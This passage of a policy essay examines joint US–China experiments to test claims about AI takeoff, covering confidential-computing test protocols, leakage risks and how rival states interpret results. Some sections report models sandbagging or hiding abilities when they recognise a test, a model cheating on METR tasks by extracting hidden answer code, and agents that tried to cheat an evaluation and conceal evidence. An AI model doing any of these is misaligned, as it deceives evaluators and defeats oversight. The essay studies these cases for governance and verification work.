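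Smaller parts of these experiments would be easier to copy. Like the seismologists in 1986, American and Chinese academics could begin without a treaty, by comparing their scores on open models. Before either government let the other inspect a secret model, the two could rehearse on a public one, taking turns as inspector, so that mistakes in the procedure would reveal nothing of value.

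## Can a result be shared without sharing the technology?

In the 1988 nuclear experiments, guards and fences kept each side's scientists away from the other's bomb design. An AI model is harder to protect, because examiners learn about a model by using it. The parties to a joint experiment have to work out what each could learn besides the agreed answer, and how to prevent it.

### What an experiment could reveal

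A model's weights are the most valuable thing that could leak, since anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A leaked training method takes longer to exploit, because a rival still needs the computing power for a training run, but it may improve every model the rival builds afterwards. The method is also harder to guard, because a visiting scientist can remember it.

Examiners can also give away techniques for drawing out a model's capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which significantly improved performance on many tasks. Some developers now build that instruction into their reasoning models. A cyber test could also reveal vulnerabilities, such as flaws in the software under attack or ways around a model's safeguards.

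Examiners also have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, and questions about weapons may reveal how much the examiners know. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside evaluation protect examiners' secrets especially poorly.

The parties can try to prevent all of these leaks, but they cannot withhold the knowledge that something is possible, because they run the experiment to find that out. For example, the British measurements of the Soviet tokamak contained no construction plans, but American laboratories still learned from them which kind of machine to build.

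Suppose a line of AI research costs 10 and would be worth 30 to a state if it worked. A state that puts the chance of success at 20% expects to get back only 6, so it does not fund the research. If a joint test shows that a rival has made the idea work, the state funds the research and gains 20, as long as it can work out the method itself.

Cryptography does not solve this problem. As *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) explains, a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else, but it still reveals the claim. The parties can make the claim less precise, for instance by announcing only that AI more than tripled the pace of research. They would then know less about how to reach the same result, but also less about how large a lead it would give.

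### Which experiments reveal least

Bucknall and colleagues use expert judgement, rather than measurement, to rate four risks of cooperation in each of four areas of AI safety. The risks are that cooperation would advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival to catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They rate all four risks as minimal for writing shared protocols, and they consider research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems, almost as safe. They consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations riskier, but rate no risk in either area above "moderate".

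Verification suits cooperation between rivals partly because the parties can limit it to facts they already know. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets states fly over each other's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But a joint experiment on AI's future is an evaluation, and nobody can list in advance everything it might uncover. Research on verification could produce tools that make evaluations leak less information, so rivals might sensibly work on those tools first.

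The paper does not rank particular experiments. Applying its four risks to those that A and B might run suggests the following order.

| Experiment | Main spillover | Likely amount |
|---|---|---|
| Both states score the same open-weight models | Ways of drawing out capabilities | Very low |
| Overseers look for planted faults in older models | Oversight methods and their weaknesses | Low |
| Teams compete to train small models cheaply | Training methods | Moderate |
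| Attackers and defenders use AI on copies of real networks | Vulnerabilities in software and infrastructure | High |
| Observers measure how much a company's newest model speeds up its research | Training methods and unreleased capabilities | Very high |

Unfortunately, the most informative experiment on takeoff would also leak the most about the technology. The contest between teams is a reasonable compromise, especially if the teams use AI assistants that are already on sale.

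Only spillover that would not have happened otherwise should count against a joint experiment. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers publish together more than researchers from any other two countries, which means many methods already pass between them.

### How to test a model without handing it over

The simplest protection is to let examiners use a model only through an interface, so that the weights stay on the owner's computers. A rival could still distill the model by training on its answers, and tests of agents produce a lot of text. Ten attempts at each of 400 tasks, with the limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt that testers used in July 2025, could produce transcripts of up to 10 billion tokens, although much of that would come from tools. An interface also gives examiners no proof of which model answered, so the owner could substitute a weaker one.

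Alternatively, the owner could bring the model to a data centre in a neutral country, where both sides could inspect the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that rivals would need confidence that no company in the chip supply chain had built in a backdoor, a hidden way to read or alter what the chip does. It is unclear what would give them that confidence, and finding out might take years of joint work. Open-source processors are easier to check but much slower than the best AI chips.

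Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with far simpler devices. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an information barrier that uses analogue circuits because nobody can fully inspect the microscopic parts of a digital chip. In an experiment, the method could tell highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake. AI inspectors cannot avoid the problem this way because a frontier model needs digital chips.

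Many modern chips can create a secure enclave, a protected area that the computer's own operator cannot read or alter. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed record of the software the enclave loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that this signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so a distant party can check which software was loaded before sending it anything secret. The attestation does not show whether that software is fair.

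Enclaves used to be too slow for large models. On a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid found that a well-configured enclave slowed the use of language models by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. They work at Confidential.ai, a company that may have an interest in low figures, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also cites a slowdown of less than 7% for a small model and almost none for a larger one. Asad and Grunseid tested only speed, not whether an attacker could break into the enclave.

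Before a test, each side can also commit to the material it will use. The owner runs the file of weights through a hash function and publishes the result, a short fingerprint of the file. Changing even one weight would change the fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same one. The examiners do the same with their questions. If the material is short and easy to guess, a rival could hash likely guesses until one matched the fingerprint. Adding a long random number to the material before hashing it prevents this.

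Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip. The owner would compute a score in private and prove that it came from the model they had committed to. In the scheme described in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor learns nothing else about the weights. But it makes the model's architecture and the test material public, and both sides might prefer to keep these secret. Such proofs also require a great deal of computation. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) identifies zkLLM as the first system that could prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

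An information barrier can limit what a test reveals, whichever machine runs it. An ideal warhead check must accept every real warhead, reject every fake and reveal nothing more, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that concern about leaks had prevented the practical use of such checks for more than fifty years.

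A barrier for AI would release only an agreed answer, such as a score. A score between 0 and 100%, rounded to a whole number, carries less than 7 bits of information. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, contains 32 billion bits. A dishonest scoring program that hid pieces of the weights in its scores would need almost 5 billion runs to copy the model. But a single run could reveal whether the model uses a particular design, which might be more useful to a rival than a random piece of the weights. Both sides should therefore read the scoring program before allowing it to run.

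### From an agreed question to an answer

Suppose A and B want to know whether A's newest model is much better at AI research than its predecessor, which is one part of their dispute about automated research. They will give both models the same 400 secret tasks and the same computing budget. The answer is yes if the new model completes at least 120 more tasks than the old one, no if the difference is 80 or less, and unclear if it falls in between. B should learn only the answer, and A should not see B's tasks before the test.

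*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for developers and auditors who do not trust each other. A and B could adapt it as follows.

| Step | What A and B do | What they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the question | They fix the budgets and the meaning of each answer | That the tasks will measure research ability |
| 2. Write the tasks | Each writes 400 tasks and publishes a fingerprint of each one. Each then inspects a random half of the other's, which they discard | That experts can recognise an unfair task |
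| 3. Write the scoring program | Both read it, build it separately and compare fingerprints | That neither has missed a hidden flaw |
| 4. Commit to the models | A publishes a fingerprint of each model | The hash function, and A's choice of models |
| 5. Prepare the machine | Both inspect it, and the enclave attests to the scoring program | The chip's manufacturer and the inspectors |
| 6. Load the secrets | A and B encrypt the models and tasks for the enclave, which checks the fingerprints | The encryption and the chip |
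| 7. Run the test | Both guard the machine, which has no outside connection | That no signal escapes, for example through power use |
| 8. Release the answer | The enclave signs one of the three answers together with all the fingerprints | The chip's signing key |
| 9. Clean up | Both watch the destruction of the machine's memory | That no copy remains |

The inspection in step 2 prevents large-scale cheating without revealing the tasks that count. If B put 20 unfair tasks among its 400, the chance that A's random half would miss them all is less than one in a million. A single unfair task would go uninspected half the time, but it would hardly affect the answer.

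Step 4 is weaker because a fingerprint shows that A did not change its models during the test, but not that it brought the right ones. A expects research to accelerate, so it might submit a weakened version of the old model to make progress look faster. In one proposal for inspecting warheads, inspectors guard against a similar trick by choosing a reference warhead from a missile in service. B could likewise require the old model to match the one that A's customers use. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, customers receive an attestation with each response, so they can check that they are using the model that the auditors tested. B would have no such check on a new model that A had not released.

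Steps 5 to 8 all depend on the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that Nvidia's attestation relies on secret keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. If a company in A's territory made the chip, B might fear that A could forge the attestation.

A and B could run the test on two machines with chips from different manufacturers and accept the answer only if both agree. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result harder to forge but the secrets easier to steal, because one broken enclave is enough to expose them. Suppose each enclave has an independent 10% chance of having a weakness that a rival can exploit. The rival would then have a 1% chance of being able to forge both results, but a 19% chance of being able to steal the model from at least one machine.

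A and B could avoid this trade-off by guarding the room as well as the chip. B would supply the chips, so it would have no reason to suspect that A had tampered with them. A would control everything that leaves the room and destroy the chips afterwards. A backdoor in the chips might still copy A's weights, but it could not send them out of the room. It could also falsify the answer, so B would have to reveal its tasks after the test so that A could repeat the run on its own machines. If the two answers differed, A and B would have a new dispute, but A would not have to accept a false result. B could not reuse the tasks after revealing them, and engineers would have to make A's models run on B's chips.

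### What works today and what does not

Companies already use interfaces and hash functions every day, but complete confidential tests are newer. Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model produced fewer than 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while the uncompressed version scored 58.9%. Most of the delay came from using ordinary processors, and Asad and Grunseid's results suggest that newer hardware would remove much of it.

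In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute on a small trial, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Falcon, Wagh and colleagues. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and public test data, so neither side had any secrets at risk.

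Google DeepMind (2026) announced a more realistic test that August. Together with OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and two other organisations, it ran a proprietary Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential benchmarks. The setup hid the questions from Google and the model from the examiners. Google calls it the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, though Flash Lite is one of its smaller models. The participants were all on good terms, whereas a hostile intelligence service would try much harder to break the protection.

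Larger experiments are not yet possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said in April 2026 that enclaves could not yet cover several AI chips at once. Asad and Grunseid have since measured one that covered eight chips in a single machine, but developers train frontier models on thousands of chips across many machines. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also describes a substantial gap between demonstrations of the technology and systems in regular use.

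Some experiments would also require a check on computing power. In the contest between research teams, a team with secret access to extra chips could win unfairly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, outlines six ways to check how a data centre uses its chips. One relies on security features in the chips, and two use external devices that monitor network traffic or physical signs such as power consumption. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Staff could start reporting violations fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

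Work on the technical methods continues. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a group of AI chips, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Another proposal would attach special devices to chips to verify how developers trained a model, but *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that such devices cannot detect what happens in data centres without them. The contest's organisers could make outside help harder to use by having all the teams work at one site, under observation.

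### Why politics may block even a secure test

American officials already object to what China can learn through an ordinary interface. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Lim and Kok report that the agencies accused six companies. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the companies had shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

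China's Ministry of Commerce called the US distillation claims groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that Beijing had itself accused American companies in July of training models on Chinese ones.

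Whoever is right, the dispute affects which experiments the United States might accept. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, Anthropic says the attacks on Claude targeted generally available models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought records of other people's conversations with American models. A short joint test of a model already on sale would therefore give China little it could not get elsewhere. Testing an unreleased model would give China something new, unless a barrier kept the model's answers inside the machine.

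Export controls could make even a well-protected test illegal. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer in response. The government was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic described the issue as narrow. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

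Under such an order, a Chinese scientist could not send a single question to the model, even in a neutral country. In the protocol for A and B, only the enclave uses the model, and the foreign scientists see only one of three possible answers. Lawyers could argue that this is not access, but nobody has tested the argument. The parties would be wise to obtain export licences before they build anything, and to agree on what happens if a government withdraws a licence halfway through.

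Chip controls create a different problem. The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips to protect its lead, and a neutral data centre would need many such chips. Chinese inspectors would also want to examine them closely, which could reveal how the chips work. Baker and colleagues see a possible benefit for exporters, because reliable checks on how customers use chips might allow the United States to replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules.

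Some forms of cooperation would avoid most of these difficulties. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an alert system for AI incidents would not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to acknowledge that both are vulnerable. The same reasoning supports the argument that they can cooperate on risk without sharing model weights. For example, a warning about an escaped agent need not include its weights. But Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that such a channel would last only if it protected sensitive information.

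The argument about parameters is sound but limited. It also applies to joint experiments, because none of the protections described here requires the owner to give its rival the weights. But it does not address the main American complaint about distillation, which is that Chinese companies learned from the models' outputs without obtaining the weights.

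## Would all parties believe the same result?

A secure protocol can produce a result without revealing the technology, but a state that dislikes the result can still reject it. It might claim that its rival rigged the test, or accept that everyone behaved honestly but dispute its rival's interpretation of the result. Running the test jointly protects fairly well against claims of rigging, but does much less to settle disagreements about what the result means.

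### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, and either a model or its developer can do it. X, the leading state in the earlier example, expects a fast takeoff and would get a larger share of the prize if a test confirmed it. Its companies would therefore want their models to look strong, while companies in Y would want theirs to look weak. If a high score also triggered limits on training, X's companies might want their models to look weak too.

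*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a small blinded exercise in which testers could not reliably tell models trained to underperform from honest ones.

A model may also underperform when its developer does not want it to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. Without such a hint, a model would first have to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model with this ability might hide its other abilities or seem safer and more cooperative than it is.

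Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models records of both and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time, and the weakest models about 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, newer ones did better than older ones.

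The study measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they then behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

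### What joint conduct adds

X and Y can each write half the tasks in secret, as in the protocol for A and B. If each then repeats the test with its own staff and computers, neither has to trust the other's scoring. Observers can watch the run to check that nobody changes the instructions, restricts the model's tools or drops an unfavorable result.

Observers also make the parties less dependent on what a developer allows others to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. But it acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

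Replication can expose a dishonest tester, but it may not expose a model that sandbags. Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of research tasks, but completes only 20% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises three-quarters of them, it will score 30%. X and Y could both run the test honestly, get 30%, and underestimate what the model can do.

They could make the tasks harder to recognise by taking them from the everyday work of researchers in both countries. If the model recognised only a quarter of them, its score would rise to 50%. They could also compare the score with the model's performance for ordinary users. A large gap would give both states a reason to investigate before accepting a low score, though it would not prove sandbagging, since users may set easier tasks.

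### One model, three time horizons

Even if nobody doubts the data, the result may depend on how the testers score it. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

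The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and published three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model did not do the task as instructed |
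| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The attempt does not show whether the model could have succeeded honestly |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Finding a loophole takes skill |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The scoring rule therefore determines whether the model's time horizon is shorter or longer than these tasks.

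X could cite 270 hours, which Transformer equates to nearly seven working weeks, as evidence that AI will soon carry out whole research projects. Y could cite 11.3 hours, which is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and conclude that nothing unusual has happened. Bengio and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled about every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, the difference between the two figures is 32 months of progress.

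Y can better argue that its figure is the official one, because METR normally counts cheating as failure. But METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That judgment may well be right, but a rival could not check those scores.

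### One model, two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests how well AI agents learn unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

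| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. The model scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did without those features at maximum effort.

OpenAI had argued for such features before Astra's release. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff complain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. They recommend testing models with the settings that OpenAI uses in its own products.

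OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is reasonable if the aim is to learn what customers can do with a model. ARC Prize prefers a common harness for comparing companies, and now publishes both results. They measure different things, and people easily confuse them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

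X could cite the higher score, since engineers will always give a model the best software they have. Y could cite the lower one and argue that the model still needs a lot of help from its maker. A state could also mislead people about who is ahead by scoring its own models with their makers' features and its rival's models without them.

### Why more data may not help

In the earlier calculation, a test that is right 75% of the time made a deal possible, assuming X and Y both accepted that figure. Now suppose they don't both accept it, while X still puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 0.8 and Y at 0.2. X believes each test has a 75% chance of pointing to a fast takeoff if takeoff will be fast, and a 25% chance if it will be slow. Y thinks AI tests always exaggerate, and expects 75% of them to point to a fast takeoff either way.

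They run 20 tests, and 15 point to a fast takeoff. X becomes almost certain that it is right. Y, which expected exactly this result, stays at 0.2. Their demands added up to 104 before the tests and add up to 112 now, so honestly gathered evidence has moved them further from a deal.

Y's view of the tests is extreme, but much smaller doubts can also prevent agreement. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study people who see the same endless series of signals. If these people know how the signals relate to the truth, their beliefs eventually converge, but if they are even slightly unsure, they may continue to disagree substantially. Acemoglu and colleagues also work out when a little uncertainty causes only a little disagreement.

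Y may therefore be rational and sincere when it rejects the result, so X should not assume that Y is lying just because the evidence has convinced X. Bullock, who studied how voters learn, similarly argues that disagreement between partisans is never clear evidence of bias.

### Agreeing on the meaning beforehand

X and Y can address this by agreeing on how to read the evidence before either knows whom it will favour. They should choose the harness, the wording of the instructions, the treatment of cheating and the score that counts as each answer before anyone has tried the models on similar tasks, because a company that already knows which settings raise its scores cannot judge those settings neutrally.

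A rule chosen in advance may still fail. METR had a rule for cheating, but the model cheated so much that METR did not trust the resulting figure. X and Y therefore also need a rule for when a run does not count. For example, if observers found cheating in more than 5% of attempts, the organisers could close the loopholes and repeat those tasks before anyone calculated a score.

Where neither side will give up its preferred method, they can use both, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with CORRTEX and seismology. X and Y could agree that an answer counts only if every accepted method supports it. If the question in METR's case had been whether the model's time horizon was longer than four hours, all three methods would have supported "yes", since even the lowest interval starts at five hours. If the question had been about 40 hours, the methods would have produced different answers,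 and the result would have been "unclear". This rule produces fewer answers, but the losing side would find it harder to dismiss them.

The parties also have to decide which results would count as good news. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch more serious problems. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Both inferences are sensible, but a pessimist who treats every possible result as a warning cannot learn anything from the test.

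ARC Prize provides a modest example of deciding in advance how to interpret a result. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI. It could therefore decline to call Astra AGI without seeming to change its standard. X and Y would need to go further and agree on what a high score would show.

### Writing down forecasts

Recorded forecasts make it harder for a party to reinterpret a result later. ARC Prize had expected AI models to need more moves than people, even in games the models could solve. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize acknowledged that the best models did not fit its expectation.

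X and Y would need to make numerical forecasts. Suppose they plan the contest between research teams, in which the newer AI model supports the case for acceleration if it more than triples the pace of progress. Both write down a 70% chance of this result if takeoff will be fast and a 10% chance if it will be slow. The newer model then more than triples the pace. By Bayes' rule, X's probability of a fast takeoff should rise from 80% to 97%, and Y's from 20% to 64%.

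Racing is now worth about 79 to X and 15 to Y. If they had agreed to split the prize 80–20 after a fast result, both should keep to the agreement. If Y said it had learned nothing from the contest, X could point to Y's own forecast.

Y could prepare for this by recording a false forecast, for instance that the result is equally likely either way. X would then know before paying for the contest that it could not persuade Y, so it could propose a different test.

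### When accepting the result is costly

A government may also deny a result it privately believes, because accepting it would be expensive or humiliating. X and Y can reduce this risk by tying the result to a decision in advance. They then only have to carry out the decision, without agreeing about the future. For instance, if the newer model more than triples the pace, the 80–20 split takes effect whatever Y's leaders say they believe.

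Under such a rule, a small difference in the score can have a large effect. Suppose X gets 80 if the measured pace is above 3 times the old one, and 60 otherwise. Moving the measurement from 2.95 to 3.05 would then gain X 20, which gives both states a strong reason to cheat or challenge the scoring. A sliding scale would be safer. If X's share rose steadily from 60 at a pace of 2 to 80 at a pace of 3, an error of 0.1 would change it by only 2.

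Y might still refuse to pay. If Y were only bluffing to get more than 20, it would have little to gain, because X values racing at 79 and would not give Y more than about 21. But leaders also think about their own careers. A leader who had promised voters that takeoff would be slow might prefer a costly race to admitting error, and a recorded forecast would make the admission more embarrassing. The parties could make refusal harder by giving money or computing equipment to a third party before the test, to be divided according to the result. That works only if both trust the third party and neither can seize what the third party holds.

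Some objections to a result are justified. After the 1958 Conference of Experts, for example, new data undermined the agreed findings. So rather than ban all objections, X and Y could list the acceptable grounds for one, set a deadline and require whoever objects to propose a further test. A sincere critic would have little reason to refuse to propose one, and someone who only wanted to delay would have to keep proposing tests that might confirm the result.

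### Could a scientific panel supply the common reading?

Governments might accept an unwelcome result more easily from independent scientists than from a rival. The *International AI Safety Report* is the most obvious candidate for this role. Bengio and colleagues drew on more than 100 experts and controlled the content themselves, with advice from representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report summarises existing research and does not recommend policies.

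X and Y disagree about how fast AI will progress, and the report says that progress by 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. This is a fair account of the evidence, but it lets both states keep their forecasts. China nominated someone to the report's advisory panel, but the United States did not, although they are the two governments that most need to agree on how to read the evidence.

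The United Nations has its own 40-member AI panel. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian nominee with links to state institutions. According to Brookings, the United States took part only at working level in the July 2026 meeting where the panel presented its first report.

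Panels can also be slow. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027. The panel also writes shorter briefs, and published one on the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

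That brief shows how much room for interpretation remains after an investigation. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's conclusion that the agents' collective goal was to cheat on an evaluation and conceal the evidence. METR had concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Both may be true, since an agent might study the scorer to cheat. But a government could quote METR to play down the incident, or the panel to argue for stricter rules.

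A panel could more easily decide when governments should talk. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for an international institution that would bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. A meeting is a small burden, so a government would have less reason to dispute the measurement that triggered it.

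For a joint experiment, X and Y would do better to appoint a small panel of their own, with equal numbers from each side. The panel would decide how to interpret the results before the run and consider objections afterwards, and a finding would need a majority of each side's members. The panel should also publish its procedures, as Britain urged the UN panel to do. If the members could not agree, they would publish both interpretations and name the assumption they disagreed on. In METR's case, that assumption was how to count cheating, so the next step would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

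## Would a joint experiment replace the race or run beside it?

Two parties could accept the result of a joint experiment and still race. Racing can give a state or company information about how AI will develop, a lead over its rivals, and profit from the models it builds. A joint experiment supplies only the information, so it can replace a race only if the lead and the profit would not be enough reason for the parties to race.

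Let I, L and P be the yearly value of the information, the lead and the profit, and let C be the yearly cost of racing. A party races if I + L + P exceeds C. Once a joint experiment supplies the information, racing adds only L + P. The experiment therefore ends the race if

L + P < C < I + L + P.

Suppose C is 30, I is 12, L is 15 and P is 8. Racing brings in 35, which is more than C, so the party races. If a joint experiment supplies the information, racing adds only 23, which is less than C, so the party stops. But if P were 20, the lead and the profit alone would be worth 35, and the party would keep racing.

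The experiment's result can also change L, because a lead is worth more if takeoff is fast. If the result indicates a fast takeoff, a party that was about to stop may race harder.

### When doubt keeps a race going

A government might race mainly as insurance against a fast takeoff. Suppose its AI programme costs 15 a year, earns nothing, and would save it from losing 100 if takeoff is fast. If the government puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 20%, the programme prevents an expected loss of 20, which is more than it costs, so the government keeps it. If a joint test lowers that estimate to 10%, the programme prevents an expected loss of only 10, and the government can close it. In this case the experiment replaces the race, because the government had no reason to race except the risk of a fast takeoff.

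Some historical evidence suggests that shared facts can calm a rivalry. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) cites a study by Tchaouchev of fifteenth-century artillery. Uncertainty about how well cannons worked fuelled conflict at first, but later demonstrations in battle aligned states' beliefs and reduced conflict. Those states learned by fighting, an especially destructive form of competitive revelation, and a joint trial of the cannons might have taught them much of the same.

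Scientists on the Manhattan Project had feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the work continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but hardly anyone followed him. The bomb had become valuable to the United States for other reasons.

### Racing with the facts already known

Companies that know the danger may race anyway. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple racing game. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum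 chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%. Their rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind tended to take more risks. Unlike in an AI race, each player's unsafe choices endangered only that player. Still, the game suggests that a joint finding about danger may do little to restrain either side while each can see the other pressing ahead.

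In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates two reasons why informed companies race. In the model, three companies that all know the danger decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake, and a company that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. When the companies race, they get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%.

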